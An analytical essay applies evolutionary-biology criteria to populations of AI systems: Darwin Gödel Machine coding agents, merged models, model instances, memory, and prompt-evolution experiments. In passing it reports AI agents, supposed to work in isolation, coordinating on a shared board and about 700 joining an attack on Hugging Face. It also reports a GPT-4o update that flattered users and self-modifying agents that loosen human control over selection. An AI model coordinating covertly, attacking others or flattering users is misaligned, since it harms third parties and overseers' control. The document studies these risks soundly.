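Favouring agents with high scores works only if their descendants also tend to do well. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this on finished family trees. They found the best score among each agent's descendants, leaving out the agent itself, and calculated how strongly it correlated with the number the search had used to choose parents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, SICA, this number is essentially the agent's own score. Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, instead uses the share of tests passed by the agent and all its descendants together, a group biologists call a clade.

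| System and basis for choosing parents | SWE-bench subset | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine: own score | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| SICA: own score | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine: clade's record | 0.778 | 0.626 |

These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues removed the branch containing the best descendant before calculating the clade's record. The high correlations therefore mean that the results of an agent's other descendants predict fairly well how its best one will do. Dairy farmers use the same principle when they judge a bull by his daughters' milk.

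A correlation of 0.285 means that parents' own scores account for only about 8% of the variation in their best descendants' scores. Suppose the best descendants' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and the relation is linear. Choosing a parent one standard deviation above average then raises the expected score of its best descendant by about 1.4 points, compared with 3.9 points if the correlation were 0.778. Weak inheritance of fitness therefore slows cumulative selection but doesn't stop it. If variation stayed the same, equally strict selection would need nearly three times as many rounds to achieve the same gain at the lower correlation.

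Part of the weakness comes from noise in the tests. An agent that would solve half of all possible tasks will typically score about 6 points off that figure on a random sample of 60 tasks and about 16 points off on a sample of 10. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses small samples first and reserves larger ones for promising agents, because testing is expensive. But noise can't explain all of it. If agents' true abilities have a standard deviation of 8 points and the noise has one of 6, the noise alone would reduce a perfect correlation only to 0.8. An agent can also be good at fixing bugs without being good at redesigning itself, and a useful change may leave little room for further ones.

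The correlations differ from heritabilities in the usual sense because they concern an agent's best descendant, not its average child. An agent with many descendants has more chances of producing a high scorer. An agent and its child often share the same best descendant, so they are not independent cases. Each system's figure also comes from its own family tree. Without the weighting, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's advantage on SWE-bench shrinks to 0.51 against 0.41, but grows on Polyglot.

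In practice, the clade method found a slightly better agent than the Darwin Gödel Machine did, using 517 processor-hours instead of 1,231. Its best agent solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7%), and the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 32 (53.3%).

*Beneath the Surface* (2026) compared parents more directly. In each of four groups, it gave four parents three independent attempts each to produce a better child. The highest-scoring parent was never the one whose children improved most. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same result would occur in nearly a third of such experiments if scores had nothing to do with improvement. A high-scoring parent also leaves its children less room to improve, and they may still be the best in the group.

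Inheritance helps compared with starting from scratch. In *AgentGA* (2026), agents that receive a parent's files, including its code and a summary of what it tried, continue to beat their parents in about two out of three contests as the parents improve, while agents that start from scratch win less often.

### Better-informed mutations

Newer systems focus on how offspring differ from their parents. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) adds a component that learns to predict the effect of a change before an agent makes it. In the median run, the average score of all descendants rose from 17% to 29.5%, and the share good enough for full testing rose from 5% to 45%. Selection came after these changes, so the new variants were better because the changes were better directed.

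In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents learn from comparisons. An agent may edit itself after looking at several of its own test results, or after seeing how an agent from another lineage handled a task the first agent failed. Suppose a failed task depends on ten parts of the code, two of them faulty. An editor that picks one part at random has a 20% chance of finding a fault. If a comparison rules out six sound parts, the chance rises to 50%. When the comparison is with another lineage, the failing agent works out what the other did differently and writes its own version, so a trait can cross between lineages without any code being copied.

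With the language model unchanged, this system raised a Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the method, but it assumes an additive landscape, on which each corrected fault brings the agent one step closer to a perfect design. Whether real agents face such a landscape remains an open question under this argument. The mathematical model shows why a benchmark with many tasks can raise C. Each task is all-or-nothing, as EQU was in Avida, but different tasks depend on different parts of the code, so partial progress still raises the total score.

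### Evolving mixtures of models

Evolutionary model merging is a search over ways to combine the weights of existing models. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. They started with one Japanese model and two English mathematics models, all fine-tuned from the same base, Mistral-7B. A recipe for combining them consisted of two numbers for each model, one for how strongly its changes from the base count and one for how many of those changes to keep.

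Their algorithm generates a small batch of recipes around a central point, builds and tests the merged models, and moves the centre towards the recipes that scored best. The formula they used gives a batch size of nine for recipes of six numbers, so 1,000 trials take about 110 rounds. A new recipe has no single parent here, because several earlier recipes contributed to the centre it was generated from.

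The merged models inherit their weights from the same three source models in every round. If a merged model does well, the next round inherits information about its recipe but not its weights. *EvoGM* (2026) instead uses the best merged models as the sources for the next round, which produces a lineage of weights over several generations.

The model made with the evolved recipe scored 52% on 250 test problems not used in the search, compared with 30% for the best source model. Merging the same models by the same method with commonly recommended settings gave 35.2%, an older method gave 4.4%, and stacking layers from two of the models without optimisation gave 0%.

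Averaging the parameters of fine-tuned models works mainly because the models stay close to their common base, so their corresponding parts still do much the same job. Networks trained separately may do the same calculation with their parts in a different order. If one part detects numbers and another detects Japanese in the first network, and these roles are reversed in the second, averaging produces two parts that do neither job well.

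A population experiment in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Merging a model with its ancestor from three generations earlier scored 0.66, compared with 0.27 for merging it with a contemporary from another lineage. The ancestor lacked the lineage's three newest skills but shared its internal conventions. The population has inheritance and variation but does not meet the minimal conditions, because no lineage is ever removed or reproduces more than another.

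For C, this means the landscape is fairly smooth between close relatives and rough elsewhere. Even among relatives, the gap between 35.2% and 52% shows that settings matter. Stacking layers is riskier, since Akiba and colleagues found that even swapping two neighbouring layers makes a model worse. Their search found a stacked model that scored 36.4%, but it needed extra scaling factors between the layers.

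Smoothness also makes evolution less necessary. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method, finds similarly good recipes with far fewer tests, especially when the search covers only mixing proportions. It fits a model of how settings affect scores and uses that model to choose the next trial, without reproduction.

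### Rating the two kinds of search

The ratings below treat versions of an agent's code as the members in one case and merging recipes in the other.

| Parameter | Archive of coding agents | Evolved merging recipes |
|---|---|---|
| H | High for code, low to medium for performance | Medium |
| V | Medium | Low to medium |
| C | Medium | Medium to high between relatives, low for stacked layers |
| S | Medium | High |
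| α | Low for survival, medium for parenthood | High |
| Directedness | High for both variation and selection | High for selection, low for variation |

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps parent agents in an archive whatever happens to their offspring, so bad copies can waste effort without erasing earlier progress. Without an archive, weak inheritance of performance would be more serious, because faulty copying could eliminate a good type. For recipes, H is medium because each new one combines influences from several predecessors.

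The agents all descend from one founder and use the same language model, which limits V, though nearly every birth brings a new feature. Merging can produce something new only by combining what the source models have. In a review of earlier work, *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* notes that populations drawn from a fixed pool of parents stagnate as their members grow alike.

S is only medium for the coding agents because noisy tests can favour one of two equally good agents. The rule that lowers an agent's weight for each child also gives two identical agents different prospects if one has already reproduced. The tests of merging recipes are more reliable. Akiba and colleagues scored each recipe on 1,069 problems, which gives a sampling error of about 1.5 points, and had the models give their most probable answer each time instead of drawing one at random.

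The archive lowers α because strong agents never displace weak ones. Agents still compete somewhat, since a run has a limited number of rounds and a round used on one parent is unavailable to another. Competition can be much stronger in model merging. In *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* (2026), a merged model enters the population only by scoring higher than an existing member and replacing it. More competition does not always improve results, though, as the greedy version of the Darwin Gödel Machine showed.

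Both populations meet the minimal conditions, and selection in them accumulates improvements over several steps. The coding agents are closer to the paradigm than any population of models considered so far. However, they had only 80 births, compared with millions in an Avida run, and much of each improvement comes from the language models that propose it.

### Who sets the test?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry count evolutionary search over prompts and models among the developments pushing AI towards open-ended evolution. According to Boudry, they think techniques like the Darwin Gödel Machine are "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario, and stress that the process improves the agents' coding ability as well as their scores. HUN-REN adds in its account of their paper that evolvable AI could pass on acquired traits. The Darwin Gödel Machine already does this in one sense, since a child's new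 feature is a response to tests its parent failed.

Boudry replies that people chose SWE-bench and Polyglot, and that success on them largely determines which agents have offspring. No agent reproduces on its own or escapes the criteria people imposed. This makes the system a breeder scenario by Müller and colleagues' own definition. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports that both sides accept that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely. They still disagree about whether such control will last as the technique develops.

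Boudry illustrates his point with a comparison he credits to the AI model Claude, in which the Darwin Gödel Machine resembles a corn breeder and Tierra resembles bacteria in a dish with an antibiotic. But a person put the antibiotic in the dish without choosing which bacteria would divide. People likewise design the Darwin Gödel Machine's test, and a formula chooses the individual parents. The difference is that a bacterium divides by itself, while a coding agent reproduces only when the surrounding program calls on it.

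The five parameters do not measure any of this. Two populations of coding agents could have the same code, the same error rate and the same rule for turning success into offspring. In the first, success means solving benchmark tasks that researchers selected. In the second, agents do paid programming jobs for strangers, and a program spends their earnings on running modified copies. If the jobs are as varied and as difficult as the benchmark tasks, H, V, C, S and α will be the same in both populations. But the researchers could select for something else by replacing their benchmark, whereas nobody in the second case could change what all the customers want.

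A note on directedness covers part of the difference, but it should include who sets the test, who can change it and who can stop reproduction. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues control all three. They fixed the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits.

Later work loosens some of these controls. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents rewrite the procedure that generates their successors, while keeping the archive and the exploration around it. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) examines whether agents can decide which changes to keep without testing the new versions on tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest evolving the tasks along with the agents. Each of these changes would give people less control over what counts as success, even if people still started every run and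 could end it.

Unwanted traits can spread even when people control the test, as in the earlier example of an open-weight model that exploits a benchmark's flaw. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could amplify the resulting faults over generations. They found no harmful behaviour in their agents. If such a fault appeared, researchers could use the archive to trace when it arose and which agents inherited it, but the selection rule would keep favouring those agents until someone changed the test.

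## Running copies of a single model

The coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine all call the same language model and differ only in the code around it. Without that code they would be ordinary instances of one model, like the thousands that a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs at any moment. One server usually handles many conversations with a single loaded copy of the weights, so it makes sense to count each separate conversation or agent run as one instance in this population.

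### Exact copies

Copies of a weights file are normally exact, because a computer can check each copy against the original and send it again if even one bit differs. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares several ways a language model might reproduce and concludes that a model that only copies its weights file "cannot evolve". In organisms, selection tends to lower mutation rates, since most mutations that have any effect are harmful, but chance and the resources that accurate copying takes keep the rate above zero. Nothing similar prevents a language model from copying its own file without error.

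Instances with the same weights still behave differently. They work on different texts, and a model usually picks each word partly at random, so two instances with the same task may solve it in different ways. But ordinary use does not change the weights, and a new instance normally starts without the other instances' contexts.

The Price equation shows why such differences don't carry over to later instances. Suppose four instances attempt a task and two of them find a useful method. The provider then starts three new instances for each success and one for each failure. If new instances inherited the method, six of the eight would have it, and the share would rise from 50% to 75%. But they all start from the same stored weights, so none of them has it. Selection adds 25 percentage points and restarting from the stored weights subtracts 75, which brings the share to zero. Some of the new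 instances may find the method again, but they are no more likely to do so than the first four were.

A model that grows from 10,000 instances to a million has not evolved, just as a computer virus does not evolve by making identical copies of itself. The fidelity of heredity (H) is high, but heritability in the statistical sense is undefined, because offspring can't be regressed on parents when all the parents are the same.

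### Where a new instance comes from

Whether instances reproduce is also doubtful. In his 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith starts from the idea that in reproduction, particular earlier individuals are mainly responsible for a new one of the same kind. He contrasts reproduction with growth and with new individuals appearing without definite parents. A new instance has no definite parent among the running ones, because the provider's software creates it by loading the stored weights. The result would be the same if no other instance had ever run.

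Scaffolded reproduction better describes how the weights file is copied. When an engineer copies the file to a new data centre, the copy has a definite parent, and an undetected error in the original would reappear in the copy and in copies of the copy. HIV is also a scaffolded reproducer, but it varies so much because its genes are copied with frequent errors. File-copying software, by contrast, is designed partly to prevent errors.

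The one exception is that software can duplicate an instance together with its context, as when a user splits a conversation into two branches. The new branch has a parent and inherits everything in the conversation up to the split. Anyone who kept branching from the most successful conversations would be applying selection, but to text rather than weights.

Some biologists would avoid the question of parenthood by treating all the instances as one individual. Daniel Janzen argued in 1977 that the dandelions in an asexual line are parts of a single scattered plant, in effect a large tree without a trunk. Godfrey-Smith rejects this as a general rule because it implies that a bacterium does not reproduce when it divides without mutating. The choice hardly matters for identical instances, because neither a single individual that grows and shrinks nor a large population without heritable differences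 can evolve.

### Stored weights as a germ line

An animal's body is a closer comparison. The stored weights correspond to the germ line, which gives rise to eggs or sperm, and the instances correspond to the other body cells. Godfrey-Smith (2014), in the *Individuals* chapter of his philosophy of biology textbook, treats B, G and I as marks of genuine reproduction in collectives, and we can use all three to test this comparison.

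B, the degree of bottleneck, looks high because every instance begins from one stored file, much as every cell in a body descends from one fertilised egg. Godfrey-Smith thinks bottlenecks matter because a small mutation at the start of a life can have many effects later. Likewise, a small change to the stored weights can affect every conversation the provider runs from then on.

G, the specialisation of reproductive parts, is also high as long as developers build the next model without using anything the instances did. However well or badly an instance handles a conversation, its context disappears and the stored weights stay the same, just as mutations in an animal's liver cell don't affect its eggs.

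The integration of the whole (I) is usually low. An instance translating a letter does not need another that is debugging a program, and if either crashes, the other keeps running. Godfrey-Smith contrasts a bee colony, which has an elaborate division of labour, with a school of fish. Most instances are even less connected than the fish, which at least react to each other.

The comparison has a more basic problem, which is that instances do not divide as body cells do. In the 2009 book, a collective's integration is an achievement because its parts can reproduce largely by their own means. Body cells mutate as they divide. Godfrey-Smith quotes an estimate by the biologists Austin Burt and Robert Trivers that every possible single-letter mutation occurs somewhere in a human body hundreds of times a day. Daughter cells inherit these mutations, and some of them lead to cancer. An instance that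 goes wrong has no descendants to inherit the fault.

It is misleading to call instances de-Darwinized, because they never evolved independently. The ancestors of body cells did, and in a few cases body cells have completely regained that ability. A tumour that spreads between dogs and another that spreads between Tasmanian devils have become independent lineages, with mutation and selection over many generations. This was possible because a tumour cell can still divide and pass on its changes, whereas an ordinary instance can do neither.

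| Parameter | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| H | High | Every instance starts from an exact copy of the same weights |
| V | Low | Instances behave differently, but new ones do not inherit the differences |
| C | Medium | Small changes to weights often have small effects, but no instance tries any out |
| S | Low | Demand and server capacity decide how many instances run and for how long |
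| α | Low | Instances may compete for servers, but none has offspring for another to displace |
| Directedness | High for numbers, none for variation | The provider decides how many instances run, and all of them start the same |

Identical instances of a model don't meet even the minimal conditions for a Darwinian population. They are further from the paradigm cases than ordinary computer viruses, which also lack useful variation but do produce their own copies.

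### What would make differences last?

V would rise if what an instance learned could persist after the instance ends. This could happen through lasting memory, fine-tuning for individual users, or training the next model on records of earlier conversations. These differ mainly in which later instances receive the change.

Memory carries differences that arise in one instance over to later instances that serve the same user. In April 2025, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations as well as facts the user had asked it to save. Two users' assistants can now become quite different even though they run on the same weights, and the differences can survive when OpenAI replaces the model. In that case, the member of the population that persists is the memory store rather than the instance.

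But each store normally has only one successor, which is the same store with a few more entries. Godfrey-Smith points out that a caterpillar turns into only one butterfly, and that when nothing multiplies, members can differ in fitness only if the population shrinks. Suppose 50 users have talkative assistants and 50 have terse ones, and then 10 users in the first group and 30 in the second stop using theirs. The talkative share rises from 50% to 67%, although the number of talkative assistants falls from 50 to 40. This is culling, which can't multiply a good variant. Reproduction would begin if, say, a company copied its best salesperson's assistant, including its memory, for fifty new employees.

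Fine-tuning for one user changes weights instead of notes. The provider might store a small adapter for each customer and load it whenever that customer starts a conversation. Only that customer's later instances would inherit the change, and they would inherit it almost perfectly. For selection to accumulate improvements, the provider would have to give new customers copies of adapters that had worked well for earlier ones, then let those copies diverge in turn. The result would resemble a family of open-weight models inside one company. One of Hintze's modes of reproduction is similar. In it, a model copies its weights and fine-tunes the copy on a collection of texts, which is also inherited and varied. He did not test this mode.

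If developers train the next model on logs, the records of conversations, something that a few instances did may become part of the weights from which all future instances start. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use consumers' conversations for training unless they opted out. Training on logs weakens the comparison with an animal's germ line, because the instances, which correspond to the animal's body, now affect the next generation. An oak is a closer comparison because it has no germ line set apart early in life, and a mutation in the growing tip of a branch can reach that branch's acorns. But each acorn carries the genes of its own branch, whereas training pools the logs of many instances into one model, so no instance has an offspring of its own.

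How well a rare behaviour survives this pooling depends on sampling. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* models a learner that trains on n samples of its parent's output and reproduces the frequencies it finds there. This is mathematically the same as genetic drift in the Wright-Fisher model, a standard description of how a population changes by chance when each generation is a random sample of the one before. A behaviour with frequency p appears in the sample with probability

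1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one conversation in 10,000 contains a clever trick, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including it, and a sample of 10,000 has about a 63% chance. A trick left out of the sample is lost unless a later instance finds it again or it arrives from elsewhere. Even in a lineage with no losses of that kind, the expected diversity of behaviour is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation, where n is the sample size.

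In the paper's experiments, networks that generate sequences lost diversity more slowly than drift alone would predict, because they also gave some probability to outputs that were absent from their training data. The paper also cites evidence that the absolute number of examples can matter more than their share. About 250 documents were enough to install a rare behaviour in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models were trained on twenty times as much data as the smallest. A few hundred unusual conversations might therefore influence a new model even if they made up a tiny part of its training data, but developers usually filter logs before using them.

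When developers filter the conversations they use for training, behaviours can spread by selection rather than drift. Suppose flattery occurs in 1% of conversations, and users' ratings make developers three times as likely to choose a flattering conversation for training as any other. If each new model reproduced the frequencies in its training data, flattery would rise to about 3% after one round and 45% after four. User ratings seem to have had a similar effect on an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and that its changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Because OpenAI reversed the update within days, the episode shows that ratings from deployment can shape a model,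 but not that such changes accumulate over many generations.

Of these routes, only training on logs reaches every user by default, and it does so through later models. It gives a new model a clearer parent than shared code does, but it does not make the instances a Darwinian population.

### The agents of July 2026

Instances can influence each other directly if they can exchange messages, as many did in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, based on several of its models, to test their cybersecurity skills. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and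 Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at the safety organisation Redwood Research. They examined the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices.

At first glance, this looks like rapid evolution. More than 50 agents were using the board within a few hours of the first message, and more joined when OpenAI launched further sets of agents on 10 and 11 July. A new behaviour appeared, and once the attack began, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in.

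But agents did not gain offspring by joining the attack. In the growth Wijk and colleagues describe, OpenAI launched the new agents, which then learned what the others were doing by reading the board. If the earlier agents had behaved differently, the new ones would still have started with the same weights, and would have acted differently only after reading different messages. The behaviour spread horizontally, between agents that already existed.

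A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins of the same kind misfold. Godfrey-Smith very much doubts that this is reproduction, because the prion reshapes a protein that already exists and causes only one of its features. The board likewise changed what the agents did without creating any agents.

Some influences could be traced to one agent, a coordinator that sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided up and passed on. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. These chains of assignments might count as lineages of instructions, with messages as the members of the population, but they are not lineages of agents, because an agent could take assignments from several others and was usually already running before it received any.

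For a few days, the group also became more integrated than most collections of instances. Agents specialised as coordinators and recruiters and developed signals for stopping one another's work, though their cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. This willingness to help must have come from training and from what the agents read. In their written reasoning, they described the shared research as broadly useful and showed a general inclination to help their "peers". Kin selection, in which helping evolves because it benefits relatives that share the helper's genes, would be a likely explanation for such behaviour in ants or cells, but nothing in the account suggests that helping led to more agents of the helper's kind.

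Activity fell sharply once many runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators of the attack that Wijk and colleagues identified. The behaviour could reach a later model only by some other route, such as developers using the transcripts in training, as examples either to follow or to avoid. So the incident does not show natural selection among instances, but even without it, about 700 agents took up a harmful project within days. Shared weights may have made this easier, because a message that persuades one instance is likely to persuade others like it, much as a disease that kills one Red Delicious tree threatens the whole orchard.

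### Could people and AI reproduce together?

The population might look different if each member were a pair made up of a person and the AI system they use. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has proposed that such pairs could become individuals in their own right. His *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) compares this with earlier transitions in which things that once reproduced separately became parts of a larger reproducing whole, as bacteria did when they became the mitochondria of our cells. He calls a transition autogenic if one of the parts originated inside the lineage, as AI did among humans.

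His central condition is that reproduction and heredity must occur at the level of the composite. Pairs would have to vary, differ in how many descendant pairs they leave, and resemble the pairs they came from. Close cooperation is not enough, since people have depended on tools and language for a very long time without forming a new kind of individual with them.

Rainey describes three routes. In the first, AI systems influence human evolution but have no offspring, a state he calls "persistence without descent". He puts current language models here. Companies retrain and update them, and the improvements carry over, which he likens to the Lamarckian inheritance of acquired traits. In the second, AI systems that reproduce by themselves form partnerships with people. In the third, a stable rule gives children AI systems derived from their parents', so the AI doesn't need to copy itself. Rainey's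 2023 paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already suggested that the partners might eventually "replicate as one". It also explained how an environment can give groups Darwinian properties that they lack by themselves, which he calls ecological scaffolding. Laws or schools could provide this scaffolding if they enforced the rule in the third route.

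Present use falls well short of this. A child who opens an account gets the same model as the neighbours' children, whatever the parents used. Families hand down devices, subscriptions and settings, as Rainey notes, but nothing ensures that these preserve differences between families' AIs. Even a rule that each child's assistant must start with the parents' stored memories would supply only heredity. For selection to act on the pairs, those memories would also have to affect how many children people have. Providers also replace their models many times in one human generation, so the inherited part would have to stay recognisable through those changes.

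Rainey warns that if a composite evolved, people might not be the part in control. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus, and he sees no reason in evolutionary theory why humans would escape a similar fate merely because they built the AI. He acknowledges that the analysis is speculative. The warning also applies only once selection begins to act on composites, so it can't be used to judge how likely that is.

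Businesses may be a more plausible starting point than families because they don't have to wait for a human generation. Companies vary and compete, but in Rainey's view they do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. That could change if a company stored its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in an AI system that others could copy to a new site with new staff. The new business would resemble its parent in ways that it could pass on in turn. Renting a standard model doesn't achieve this, because competitors can rent the same one, so a new branch inherits nothing distinctive from its weights.

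## Agents that pass on strategies and prompts

Two agents that run on identical weights can still differ in a lasting way if each works from its own written instructions and new agents receive versions of those instructions. The members of this population are the agents, each with its own text, and an agent's parents are the agents whose texts were used to produce its own. The shared model is part of the scaffolding, since it writes the new texts and acts on them. In a simulation, researchers can record which texts were copied from which agents. Parenthood is much harder to establish outside the laboratory, where people post prompts that they say will recreate a particular chatbot character.

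### The donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a game about generosity. Each agent starts with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the agents meet in pairs, and one member of each pair decides how much to give the other. The recipient gets twice that amount, so everyone gains if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by giving nothing. No two agents meet twice, so an agent can benefit from its generosity only through its reputation. Donors see a short record of how the recipient and the recipient's earlier partners behaved.

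Each agent writes a short strategy before playing. After the game, the six richest agents survive and the other six leave. Six new agents read the strategies and scores of all the survivors and are told to modify this advice into their own strategies. The game then starts again. A run lasts ten generations.

Three models had five runs each, and all agents in a run used the same model. Cooperation clearly rose only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in three of its five runs. Average donations began at 50% to 54% in those three runs and at 44% and 47% in the other two. In each model's best run, the share that agents donated rose by an average of 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. In another version, donors could spend some of their own resources to reduce a recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14% of encounters and ended up with far fewer resources,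 whereas Claude agents did it in only 0.06% and ended up with more.

It is less clear that selection caused these changes. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Donations may have changed partly because of how each model rewrites advice, which Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge they did not rule out. Parenthood is also hard to assign, because every new agent reads the same six texts. A survivor has more influence than an agent that leaves, but the design does not give one survivor more offspring than another.

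All three models date from 2024, and their makers have long since replaced them. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three other games that set individual gain against the common good. They simulated 512 users, each of whom chose a model and told it either to be selfish or to put the group first. Users then compared their earnings with those of random peers and tended to copy the choices of peers who had earned more.

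After 2,000 generations of play in groups of 64, only 9% to 19% of users had assistants that put the group first, depending on the game. The population's total earnings were 4% to 23% of the way from the lowest possible to the highest. In groups of four, they were 57% to 91% of the way, probably because some small groups consist entirely of cooperators by chance and earn enough to attract imitators. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a bias towards cooperation persists under selection in a population of 12, and notes the apparent tension with results from hundreds of agents. Different group sizes might explain some of this tension.

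Users in the study by Willis and colleagues inherit a choice of model and attitude, but not a strategy. Whenever either choice changes, the assistant draws a new strategy from a set that the models wrote beforehand. Because users can inherit only six combinations, selection can make some of them more common but cannot build a better strategy out of an earlier one. Queller's populations of single DNA letters had the same limitation, because they had only four possible kinds of member.

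### A market with a random control

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included the control that the donor game lacked. Its populations had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried to solve the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) of output.

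When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. Its prompt came from one of the five most profitable survivors, chosen at random, and the model rewrote that prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had information about how the market paid, so any adaptation had to come from selection. In the control, two randomly chosen agents left each round, and each replacement had a randomly chosen parent.

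| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer | Founding lineages left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| Random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

These are averages over ten runs per condition. The 29-point rise in the control, where replacement was random, was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting alone may make prompts more thorough. Selection may therefore not explain all of the 57-point rise in the market with fines. This bias probably explains less than half of that rise, because the market with fines had only about 18 births per run, compared with about 50 in the control. Where tokens cost money, selection had to overcome the bias toward thoroughness.

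The family trees also suggest selection. About two agents left per round in both the token market and the control, but the leading lineage ended up with 93% of the population in the token market and 32% in the control.

Accuracy collapsed in the token market because agents that write less have less room to work through the problem, even though nobody selected for wrong answers. Across all 1,751 prompts, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits, because selection on one also changes the other. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the agents that wrote little and answered wrongly to the selfish systems that Hendrycks predicted, and point out that no agent was pursuing its own interest. The comparison depends on agents being paid in full for wrong answers. Few customers would knowingly pay for those, though some might pay if they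 couldn't check the answers.

### Estimating the parameters from a run

Estimating H requires comparing what agents do, because two prompts with few words in common may produce the same behaviour. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026), in *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*, repeatedly put negotiating agents through eight scripted situations and recorded how often each agent claimed an item or accepted an offer. They made children by combining one agent's prompt with material from a rival, and placed each child on a line with the first agent at 0 and the rival at 1.

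The baseline was essential because rewriting a prompt can move a child towards an agent from which it has inherited nothing. When a model rewrote the whole prompt with instructions to take nothing from the rival, the typical child still reached 0.30. When the model never saw the rival's replies, the typical child reached 0.39. Asking for 30% of the rival's behaviour moved the child only 0.10 beyond its own baseline. Leaving the prompt intact and adding short rules based on the rival's replies moved it 0.33, but asking for 15% moved it just as far.

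This difference affected what selection could achieve. Chong and colleagues ran populations of 12 agents for 40 generations, three times with each method, and scored them against a fixed panel of opponents. With complete rewriting, the average score rose from 0.66 to 0.738 but never exceeded the best starting prompt's score of 0.771. Selection had mostly culled the worse starting prompts. With added rules, the average reached 0.850, and all three runs beat the best starting prompt.

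Complete rewriting may transmit more than it did in this experiment, where the model saw three of the rival's replies but not its prompt. In the arithmetic market, the model rewrote the parent's prompt itself, and the response to selection suggests that much of the prompt's effect survived.

An example with invented numbers shows how to separate inheritance from the model's bias. Suppose four agents in a donor game donate different shares of their resources, and a model rewrites each agent's strategy many times to produce children.

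| Invented example | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent donates | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| Its children donate, on average | 44% | 50% | 62% | 68% | 56% |

The slope of the best-fit line through these four pairs is 0.42. A parent 10 points above the parents' average has children about 4 points above the children's average, which is a medium H at best. The average rises by 6 points although every parent had the same number of children, so the rise comes from rewriting, not selection. If the same pattern continued, each lineage would approach a donation of about 60%, wherever it started. After five rounds of rewriting, the gap between the highest and lowest lineages would shrink from 60 points to less than one. This similarity would come from the model's own tendency, though an observer who saw only the final agents might take it as evidence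 of a common ancestor.

Varied behaviour alone is not evidence of inheritance, as with running copies of a single model. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes simulated agents that began with identical prompts but reproduced at different times, some as soon as they had the minimum energy required and others after saving more.

V is the spread of behaviour, tracked over time. In the invented example, the standard deviation of the lineages falls from about 22 points to 9 in one generation, though differences among siblings would restore some of the spread. Chong and colleagues' experiment shows the tension between V and H in real runs. By the fortieth generation, five to ten of the 12 agents in each run with added material were copies of another agent, compared with one to three under complete rewriting. Willis and colleagues measured diversity by comparing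 how strategies respond to every possible history of a short game. In the public goods game, the selfish strategies were about half as varied as the cooperative ones, so a selfish takeover would also reduce V.

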